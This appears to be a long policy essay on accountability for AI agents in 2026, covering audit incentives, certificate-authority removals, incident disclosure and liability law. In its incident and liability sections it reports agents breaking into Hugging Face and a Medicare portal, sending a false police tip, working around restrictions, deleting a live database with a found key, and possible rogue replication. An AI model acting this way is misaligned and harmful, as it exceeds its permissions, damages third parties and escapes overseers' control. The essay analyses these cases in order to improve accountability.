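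Regulators, auditors and factories had all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable, and factories could buy one for less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator was supposed to rely on the reports but gave most of them only a cursory review. The market continued even though the regulator knew the information was bad, because factories still had to file a report and still chose who wrote it.

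Duflo and colleagues then changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Other factories paid an average of 24,000.
3. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
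4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest auditors. Pollution from the factories in the trial also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator kept those, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

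The new system did not end false reporting. Under it, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. The trial also introduced all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. For example, if a factory can still choose its auditor, the auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, however well the job pays. But they offer some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

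A review of credit ratings supports the idea that who pays for a rating can affect it. The review cites a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

In a similar scheme for agents, a marketplace could assign a score provider to each agent at random and pay the provider from a levy on all deployers. An independent tester could then place ordinary-looking orders with some of the agents and compare the results with their scores. Testing a small share of agents would probably be enough to catch a provider that falsified many scores. In Gujarat, an audit team could take on up to 15 factories a year. If each factory had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team that falsified its reports for all 15 would escape every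 check with a probability of 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

Looking for similar clustering in agents' scores would be an even easier test. If marketplaces commonly require a score of 0.7, and a provider gives many agents 0.71 and very few 0.69, someone should look more closely. The pattern could be innocent, because deployers might improve their agents just enough to pass. In Gujarat, only repeated measurements ruled out the equivalent explanation.

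The comparison has limits. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later, but an agent may have a new model or new instructions by then. Gujarat also had a regulator that could force factories to take part and punish the worst polluters. Without that power, accurate reports might have changed nothing. Somebody also has to pay for the audits, and in Gujarat the researchers had raised the money for the central fund. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had changed auditors' incentives so fundamentally.

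### How browser makers drop a certificate authority

A secure website shows each visitor's browser a certificate that ties a cryptographic key to the site's web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, usually to websites that pay for them. A careless authority might give a criminal a certificate for a bank's address, which would help the criminal impersonate the bank. Almost no visitor knows which authority issued a site's certificate, so visitors cannot put pressure on careless authorities.

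Each web browser has a list of certificate authorities it accepts, and it shows a full-page warning if a site's certificate comes from any other. A browser maker can remove an authority from the list, and its browser then stops accepting that authority's certificates for all users.

In early 2015, Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities, accounting for more than 30% of valid certificates. That September, Google discovered that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission, apparently for internal testing. Google then required Symantec to record all its new certificates in public logs. In January 2017, an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched such logs and found more certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partner firms that had issued at least 30,000 certificates.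 Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number of improper certificates at 127.

Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, and Mozilla followed a similar plan for Firefox. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in the buyer.

In November 2024, Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust, a smaller authority, and Mozilla soon did the same. Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Many of the errors were technical, and the main complaint was that Entrust had been slow to revoke faulty certificates and fix the causes. Certificates that Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, which gave websites time to switch to another authority. Entrust sold its public certificate business to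 Sectigo, another authority, in early 2025.

Nobody had to persuade millions of people to stop trusting Symantec or Entrust, and several features of this market made that possible.

The evidence was public. Anyone can search the certificate logs, and the owner of a web address can recognise a certificate that it never requested. An outsider like Ayer could find errors without access to Symantec's records and before anyone had suffered a loss. Authorities also have to publish reports on their mistakes, so Google could cite Entrust's own account of what it had promised.

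The decision also directly reduced the authority's income. A website pays for a certificate that browsers will accept, so when Chrome refuses the certificate, the website has to buy one from someone else. Cole and Cooley's argument that nobody will pay for a rating its users ignore therefore holds for certificates. By contrast, a website with TRUSTe's seal lost nothing when an informed visitor stopped believing the seal.

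Certificates are also easy to replace, because dozens of authorities issue them in the same format, some for free. Browser makers also receive no fees from the authorities they judge, though they have a reputation for security to protect.

### What the power to exclude costs

The same concentration gives a few companies great power over everyone else. Chrome alone has roughly two thirds of the browser market, so an authority that Google rejects has almost nothing left to sell. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it judges its own competitors. It publishes its reasons, and Mozilla debates its decisions on a public mailing list, but no independent body hears appeals. Websites that had done nothing wrong also had to replace their certificates on the browser makers' timetable.

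Size can protect a certificate authority for a while. Chrome's final rejection of Symantec came three years after the discovery of the google.com certificates, partly because a sudden ban would have blocked a large part of the web. Browsers could have rejected a small authority much sooner for the same conduct.

Governments have started to object to leaving such decisions to browser makers. A European Union law passed in 2024 requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from providers that national governments supervise. Many security researchers opposed it because they feared it would stop browsers from quickly dropping a bad provider. The trade-off is that a private company that can act within weeks is also hard to hold to account when it is wrong.

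### Who could do this for trust scores

Payment networks, large marketplaces and cloud platforms are the nearest equivalents to browser makers. A payment network that stopped accepting a provider's scores would affect thousands of merchants at once, and deployers would have to get their agents scored elsewhere.

Such a company would also notice errors far sooner than its customers would. Telling a 2% failure rate from a promised 1% takes about 790 orders, which a network with 100,000 orders a day would collect in under 15 minutes. It would still have to wait to learn which orders had failed, and merchants would have to report the failures to it.

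However, a single bad certificate can show that an authority has broken the rules, because a certificate makes only one narrow claim, that a key belongs to an address. One bad order cannot disprove a trust score, so a provider would have to commit to failure rates before anyone could fairly exclude it. It would also need to publish its scores in a dated log that it cannot edit, as certificate authorities do with their certificates. Otherwise, it could lower an agent's score after a fraud and claim to have predicted it.

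A payment network may also be less willing than a browser maker to exclude a provider. Browser makers gain little from a bad certificate, but a payment network's fees give it a reason to be lenient, and a network that sells scores might have to decide whether to exclude itself. A sensible precaution would be to let the network suspend a provider quickly but have an independent body review the decision, using test orders that neither the network nor the provider controls.

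Even then, the network would act mostly on failures that merchants and cardholders report. In Gujarat, the people who breathed the factories' smoke did not hire the auditors or read their reports, and they benefited only because the regulator had a duty to act on pollution. A payment network has no similar duty towards someone an agent harms without charging their card.

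## People and organisations that never chose to deal with the agent

In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. A trust score would not have helped the police, because a tip line has to accept messages from strangers. The police also weren't using a score provider, so they had none to leave. If such a tip had named an innocent person, that person would have been in an even worse position, with no access to the website's records and no reason to suspect that software had sent the tip.

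When an agent harms people or organisations that never chose to deal with it, they first need to learn that an agent caused the harm and who deployed it. They then need somewhere to complain, and someone who can compel the deployer to answer if it ignores them.

The best-documented cases of 2026 are in some ways easy. The agents belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had detailed logs, security staff and reputations to protect, and most of the known victims were organisations.

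| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Claude's cybersecurity tests | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 8–13 July | 19 June | Disclosed from 30 July | July |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI then linked it to its own models | OpenAI, by 12 August | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| When the affected party heard | 20 July | 10 September | Anthropic says it notified everyone affected | About two months later |
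| Explanation | A joint investigation, a public post on 21 July and a later technical report | An email, then a public account on 28 September | Public reports and one full transcript | A public report on 9 October |
| Consequences | OpenAI stopped the test and shut down the main model involved | An apology, a parliamentary hearing and plans for a regulator | Anthropic added automatic blocking and alerts | Public criticism from the police; Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

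### How Hugging Face learned whose agents they were

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, advised users to replace their access tokens and gave a contact address for anyone who thought they had been affected. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was.

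OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents in one of the company's own cybersecurity tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

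OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, but it had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service and shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the activity that led to the intrusion began the next day. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

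The incident affected other outsiders besides Hugging Face. In an update to its first public post, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and promised to keep notifying the services' owners. The account holders would then depend on each service to tell them.

### The 83 days before Medicare's agency heard

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, the agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament:

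- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September, 2:42 am.** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2:12 pm.** Agency staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September.** They confirmed that the portal had a security weakness.

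The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. The further delay of at least 29 days before it told the agency is harder to excuse. In its email, OpenAI described what the agent had reached, reported no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, and offered a briefing. OpenAI may have needed several weeks to establish these findings, but it could have sent a two-line warning much sooner. The agency then took a day and a half to open the email.

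The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, finds both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate, but calls the company's later cooperation constructive. It also faults the government's procedures, which suited malicious attacks but not an incident like this one.

### Claude's actions on other people's websites

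Anthropic disclosed two groups of incidents. The first came from cybersecurity tests of models it had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

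Anthropic disclosed the second group on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During evaluations and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

The false tip was one of these actions. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police had marked it as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip apparently did little damage, partly by luck. If officers had believed it, they might have spent those two months investigating a false lead.

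### Who asked the questions

Hugging Face was the outsider best able to judge OpenAI's explanation, because it could check it against its own records. But OpenAI is also a customer of Hugging Face, and after the attack it gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme of cybersecurity tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He may well be right, but a victim that does business with the company responsible has reasons not to question it too closely.

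Journalists and competitors had fewer such reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions because the investigation was still under way. A few days later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared the victim's 23-page account with OpenAI's brief update. OpenAI eventually published a long technical report, as it had promised. It is difficult to tell how much the pressure affected the report's contents, and the press could not compel OpenAI to answer.

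OpenAI also invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. The groups could examine evidence that Hugging Face could not, and they planned to publish their findings and the terms of the work. This makes them a useful forum for examining why the agents acted as they did. But they had no power to penalise OpenAI, and their job did not include deciding what OpenAI owed Hugging Face.

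The Medicare breach came closest to full accountability in Bovens's sense. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, where the company admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent. Parliament also examined the government's conduct, through a senator's request that led to the release of the emails and texts. Most affected strangers could not expect anything like this. OpenAI had to explain itself in public largely because the victim was a national government that could pass laws against it.

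In the Claude cases, the main forum was Anthropic itself, which decided how far to search, how serious the results were and what to change. It concluded that its models' behaviour in the cybersecurity tests was misaligned but narrow in scope, and unlikely to occur in ordinary use. It published a full transcript from one test so that others could check the analysis, which is much better than asking people to accept a summary. The changes it made, including those described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, may well prevent similar incidents. But the police department had no established procedure for questioning the company and could only criticise it.

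### How much time a company should have

The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police apparently did not know anything had happened until the companies found it in their own records. Anthropic's first review covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, and the later one 481 million transcripts. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer. Harsh penalties for every incident a company finds could therefore discourage it from looking.

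Investigations take time for good reasons. A log may contain millions of failed attempts to reach outside systems, and investigators have to find the successful ones among them and work out whom they affected. Early reports are often incomplete. OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face did not mention the accounts on four other services, which OpenAI disclosed in an update a week later. Publishing too soon can also alert criminals to a weakness that nobody has fixed.

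These reasons mostly justify delaying a public report, not a private warning. If the portal was still vulnerable, Services Australia needed to know before anyone else found the weakness. A company can send a short notice as soon as it identifies a probable victim, mark it as preliminary and send corrections later. The victim can then preserve records it might otherwise delete while the company investigates.

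Under voluntary disclosure, outsiders learn only what the company finds and chooses to report. When OpenAI reports "no evidence" that an agent accessed personal information, the claim rests largely on records that OpenAI controls. Services Australia could check some of the claim against the portal's logs, but an ordinary person whose account an agent had used would probably have no logs to check.

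### Incident-reporting duties in December 2026

Several laws already require companies to report incidents, but mostly to regulators.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives the report | Must the person harmed be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; the European Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
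| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | National regulators | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Data protection authority, normally within 72 hours | Yes, if a breach of their personal data puts them at high risk |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | No |
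| Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme | In force | Privacy regulator | Yes, if a breach of their personal data is likely to cause serious harm |
| Australia's ransomware payment rule | In force since May 2025 | Government, within 72 hours | No |
| Australian AI incident reporting | Proposed | Undecided | Undecided |

The two rules that require notice to individuals put the duty on the organisation that held the data. If an OpenAI agent stole customer records from a shop, the shop would have to warn its customers, but these rules would not require OpenAI to warn the shop. They also cover only personal information, so they would not apply to a false police tip or, if OpenAI's account is correct, to the Medicare breach.

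**European Union.** *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) states that the EU has pushed meaningful enforcement of the AI Act back to 2027–2028. That is true of the rules for high-risk systems, but developers of the most capable models already have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code signed by OpenAI and Anthropic adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify, but the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and an internal prototype carried out most of that attack.

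California's law covers an even narrower range of events. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The term also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also file reports, but all reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a victim could not use the records law to get the developer's report.

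**Australia.** The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the relevant one is only to "consider" mandatory reports with deadlines. This created no duty to report and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Headlines in November 2026 nevertheless suggested that AI companies would soon have to report, including the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) and So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026). The government plans AI safety legislation in 2027. It is also considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

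*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require reports of only a few very serious events, and would exempt those that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a structured test. The exemption makes sense for misbehaviour that stays inside a test environment, but not for an agent that has reached somebody else's systems.

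### What a duty to notify could achieve

A notification deadline normally runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident. If OpenAI had been required to notify victims within 72 hours, and that period had started on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August. That would have been 26 days earlier than it did, but still 57 days after the breach. To shorten the remaining delay, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents, or at least to check promptly whether tests had reached outside systems.

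A sensible duty to report incidents would set a lower threshold for telling victims than for telling regulators. Regulators cannot usefully examine every misdirected form, so they could reasonably receive reports of serious cases only. But the harm from one false tip falls mainly on the police department and whoever the tip names, and telling them takes very little effort. A deployer could therefore be required to notify any identifiable outsider whose private systems its agent entered, or whom its agent deceived or impersonated, even if the damage seemed small. When it cannot identify the victim, it could notify a regulator instead.

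Australia has already tried to make companies more willing to report. Its ransomware rule applies to businesses with annual turnover of at least A$3 million, among others, according to the Australian Industry Group. The bill behind it also limited how the government could use information that companies give the national cybersecurity coordinator, and created a board to review incidents afterwards, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*. Similar protection for AI incidents could encourage early reports, but it should not stop victims from learning what happened to them. Otherwise, companies could report confidentially to the government instead of telling the victims.

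The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent its email to a security address meant for tips from the public, and nobody treated it as urgent. Organisations could publish a contact for active incidents and have staff monitor it at all hours, and large developers could do the same for complaints about their agents. A notice to a private individual should use plain language and make clear what the company does not yet know.

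Anyone whose complaint the company rejects needs somewhere else to take it. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national regulator about a breach of its rules, but it does not guarantee them an explanation of the incident. The Act's specific right to complain to the AI Office about general-purpose models covers companies that build on those models, but not people harmed by them. An independent body that could order a deployer to produce records and answer within a few weeks would help far more. Without one, an affected person may have to sue to find out what happened.

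### Harms that nobody is in a position to stop

All of these measures depend on being able to identify the deployer. Scott Shambaugh waited more than a week for the operator of the agent that attacked him to come forward, and other victims may never learn who the operator was. Reid and colleagues explain that deployers are hard to identify in open environments because no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents, even though the technical standards for agent identity are fairly mature. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no reason to issue them to anyone else's.

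Credentials are also difficult to revoke, because without a central provider nobody can reliably tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current systems get around this by using credentials that expire quickly, but these do not suit an agent that runs for months. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could take on the work, but none has.

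The agents that attacked Hugging Face left each other messages and shared the credentials they found, and many separate test runs contributed to the attack. OpenAI could end the attack because it controlled every agent involved. It stopped the test, and by 25 July had halted all training and use of the main model. If similar agents had belonged to hundreds of unrelated people, each owner could have stopped only their own agents.

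Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which someone tampers with a tool that many agents use. Within hours, the attacker's instructions are running inside agents at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with each other. Stock exchanges handle sudden failures by halting trading, and software registries can withdraw a bad release. Agents would have to be halted across many platforms at once, but their operators have no forum in which to coordinate this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other people's business to stop the spread. A person whose data leaked in such an attack might receive no explanation, or dozens of partial ones.

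The problem is worse if an agent can copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown, which Reid and colleagues call rogue replication. A victim might still be able to attribute the copies' actions to whoever first deployed the agent, but that deployer might no longer be able to stop the harm. The deployer can reduce this risk beforehand by capping how much the agent may spend and how many copies it may create, but these caps don't bind other deployers.

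Finally, some dangers are visible only across a whole population of agents, such as a small group steadily gaining control of shared resources. A marketplace operator can watch for this among its own members, but nobody sees enough of the traffic on the open internet to do the same, and methods for combining many partial views are still at an early stage. It would help somewhat if deployers voluntarily shared incident reports, but these would not cover agents whose operators chose not to take part. A stranger harmed by one of those agents would not be notified and would have nobody to ask about it.

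## Legal claims, compensation and insurance

A court can order a deployer to hand over its records and pay for the harm its agent caused, but the person suing needs a claim that the law recognises. Someone who relied on an agent's answer, or sold something to it, can usually sue under contract or misrepresentation law. An affected stranger has no contract and has to use tort law, which determines when people must compensate others for harm.

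### Statements and contracts

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

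Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the statement was false and careless, and that he had reasonably relied on it. A screenshot helped his case. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but few deployers are likely to repeat the airline's argument.

Courts have disagreed about whether a warning to users protects an AI company from liability. In 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia rejected Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. But in June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

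An agent can also commit its deployer to a contract. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

If an agent exceeds its limits, courts can borrow from the law on human agents. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company is bound if its own words or conduct gave the outsider good reason to believe that the agent had permission. US law traditionally treats software as a tool rather than an agent in this sense, so a court would be reasoning by analogy. In the cloud renewal, the company would probably be bound to three years if it had honoured similar orders before. Apparent authority generally lasts until the outsider has reason to know that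 it has ended, which supports the provider in the case where the company withdrew permission a few seconds before the provider acted but published the withdrawal later.

A software error does not easily undo a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but the court held that it had no right to. Because a program cannot know about a mistake, the judges asked what the other side's programmer had known when writing the program. This approach is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote the rule that led it to accept a particular price.

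A user's permission does not oblige anyone else to deal with the user's agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that in March a US federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts, which it had the customers' permission to use but not Amazon's. The case went to an appeals court.

### An agent that buys 100 notebooks instead of 10

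Suppose a shopper asks a shopping agent to buy 10 notebooks at $30 each, and it orders 100. The bill is $3,000 instead of $300. If the shop takes back the extra 90, the shopper pays a 15% restocking fee of $405 and return postage of $95, so the mistake costs $500. It costs $2,700 if the shop refuses returns.

The merchant received a clear order and delivered what it specified. Under ordinary US contract law, the shopper can cancel over a one-sided mistake if, for example, the merchant had reason to know about it. An order for 100 washing machines from a private address might give the merchant reason to know, but an order for 100 notebooks probably would not. UETA also lets an individual cancel after making an error with a merchant's automated system, if the system offered no chance to correct it. That rule fits a shopper who types an extra zero, but it fits badly here because the shopper's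 own agent made the error.

**The card issuer and payment network.** US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card lacked actual, implied or apparent authority. The shopper gave the agent the card to buy things, so the agent probably had that authority. The other grounds for disputing a charge are mainly that the goods never arrived, that they differ from the order, or that the payment was processed wrongly. None of these applies to an order that the merchant filled correctly.

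The deployer, the company that runs the shopping agent, is the natural party to pay because its agent misread the request. Its terms of service may limit what it owes, for instance to the last year's fees, which at $20 a month come to $240, less than half the loss. The shopper also has to prove that the request was for 10, and the company may hold the only log.

The result changes with the source of the error:

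| Source of the error | Who probably bears the loss in the US |
|---|---|
| The shopper typed 100 | The shopper, unless the merchant's system gave no chance to correct it |
| The agent misread 10 as 100 | The shopper at first, then the deployer as far as its terms allow |
| The merchant's page did not make clear that it sold packs of ten | The merchant |
| A signed mandate capped the order at $400, and the payment went through anyway | The merchant or the card issuer, depending on the network's rules |

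Only the mandate reliably protects a shopper who did nothing wrong from bearing the loss, because it shows the card issuer that the payment exceeded what the shopper had authorised.

A European consumer would do better, because EU law gives consumers 14 days after delivery to withdraw from most online purchases for any reason. The shopper could return the notebooks for a refund and pay only the return postage. A business buyer has no such right in either place.

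### What a stranger has to prove

A stranger can choose among several kinds of claim, and agents cause difficulties for each.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, careless conduct, and harm that resulted from it | Few settled standards of care; loss of money alone is usually not enough |
| Vicarious liability | An employee or similar person committed a wrong in the course of the work | An agent is not a person and cannot legally commit a wrong |
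| Product liability | A defect that caused injury or property damage | Whether software is a product, and what counts as a defect in a model |
| US hacking law | Intentional access without authorisation, and usually a loss of at least $5,000 | Perhaps nobody intended the access |
| Defamation | A false, damaging statement published to others, usually with some degree of fault | Finding the publisher and showing fault |

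The rule about financial loss matters because most harm from today's agents involves money, data or reputation. A passer-by injured by an agent's mistake can sue for negligence, but shops that lose sales when a mistake closes a payment system for a day usually can't, because courts fear an unlimited number of such claims.

An employer can be vicariously liable even if the employee ignored instructions. If courts extended this rule to AI agents by analogy, an outsider harmed by an agent would no longer have to prove that the deployer was careless. Courts could also take the narrower approach of treating the agent's conduct as the deployer's own.

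US judges have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed against the company. According to PYMNTS, Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a similar theory. Claimants may also argue that a company failed to warn. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* gives the example of a vendor that did not tell deployers its agent might enter other people's systems.

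Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*), so it may not support a claim when an agent breaks into a system. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

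Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, could have argued that the operator was careless to let it publish posts about people without reading them first. To pursue that claim, he would have needed the operator's name. US courts let people sue an unknown defendant and then demand records from websites and internet providers to identify the defendant, but this takes months and involves legal fees.

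### When the deployer and developer blame each other

Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. A deployer in this position can reasonably say that the agent went far outside its task, and the developer can reasonably reply that nobody should leave such a key where an agent can find it.

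Unlike PocketOS, a stranger harmed by an agent has no contract to look to. Suppose a building manager uses an agent to save electricity and instructs it to leave the stairwells alone. The agent turns off the stairwell lights anyway, and a courier falls and suffers $200,000 of harm. The manager blames the model for ignoring a clear instruction, while the developer blames the manager for giving the agent control of every circuit in the building.

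The courier could argue that the manager was negligent because a careful manager would have blocked access to the stairwell circuits instead of relying on an instruction. This argument is fairly easy to make because the precaution is cheap and familiar. The case against the developer is harder because the courier would need to show what testing a careful developer would have done and that it would have prevented this error. In a product liability claim, many US courts would also ask for a reasonable alternative design, such as a model that stops and asks before overriding an instruction. An expert would have to show that such a model was feasible, probably using the developer's own test results.

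If the manager has only $50,000, what the courier recovers depends on how the court divides the blame:

- **The courier proves fault only against the manager:** $50,000.
- **The court blames the manager for 60% and the developer for 40%, and each owes only its own share:** $130,000, made up of the manager's $50,000 and $80,000 from the developer.
- **The shares are the same, but each owes the whole amount:** $200,000, mostly from the developer.

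US states differ on how much of a victim's compensation each defendant can owe when several are liable. In California, each defendant can owe all of the victim's medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The manager and the developer could therefore not both blame the agent and leave the courier with nobody to sue. But AB 316 does not create a new claim, and defendants can still argue that they were careful, that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else, including the other defendant, was at fault.

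Srinivasan (2026) points out that the law assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user. If the lights went off because the manager's agent and the electricity company's agent had misunderstood each other, every company involved would have "used" AI, but AB 316 would not help the courier work out which one to blame. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring records that trace such interactions.

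Claimants can sometimes sue a vendor directly. PYMNTS describes a case in which a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a software company, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The applicants had no contract with Workday. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

### European law in December 2026

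EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers (Hennis, 2026, *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*). Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it takes on the manufacturer's liability.

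The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules would greatly help the courier.

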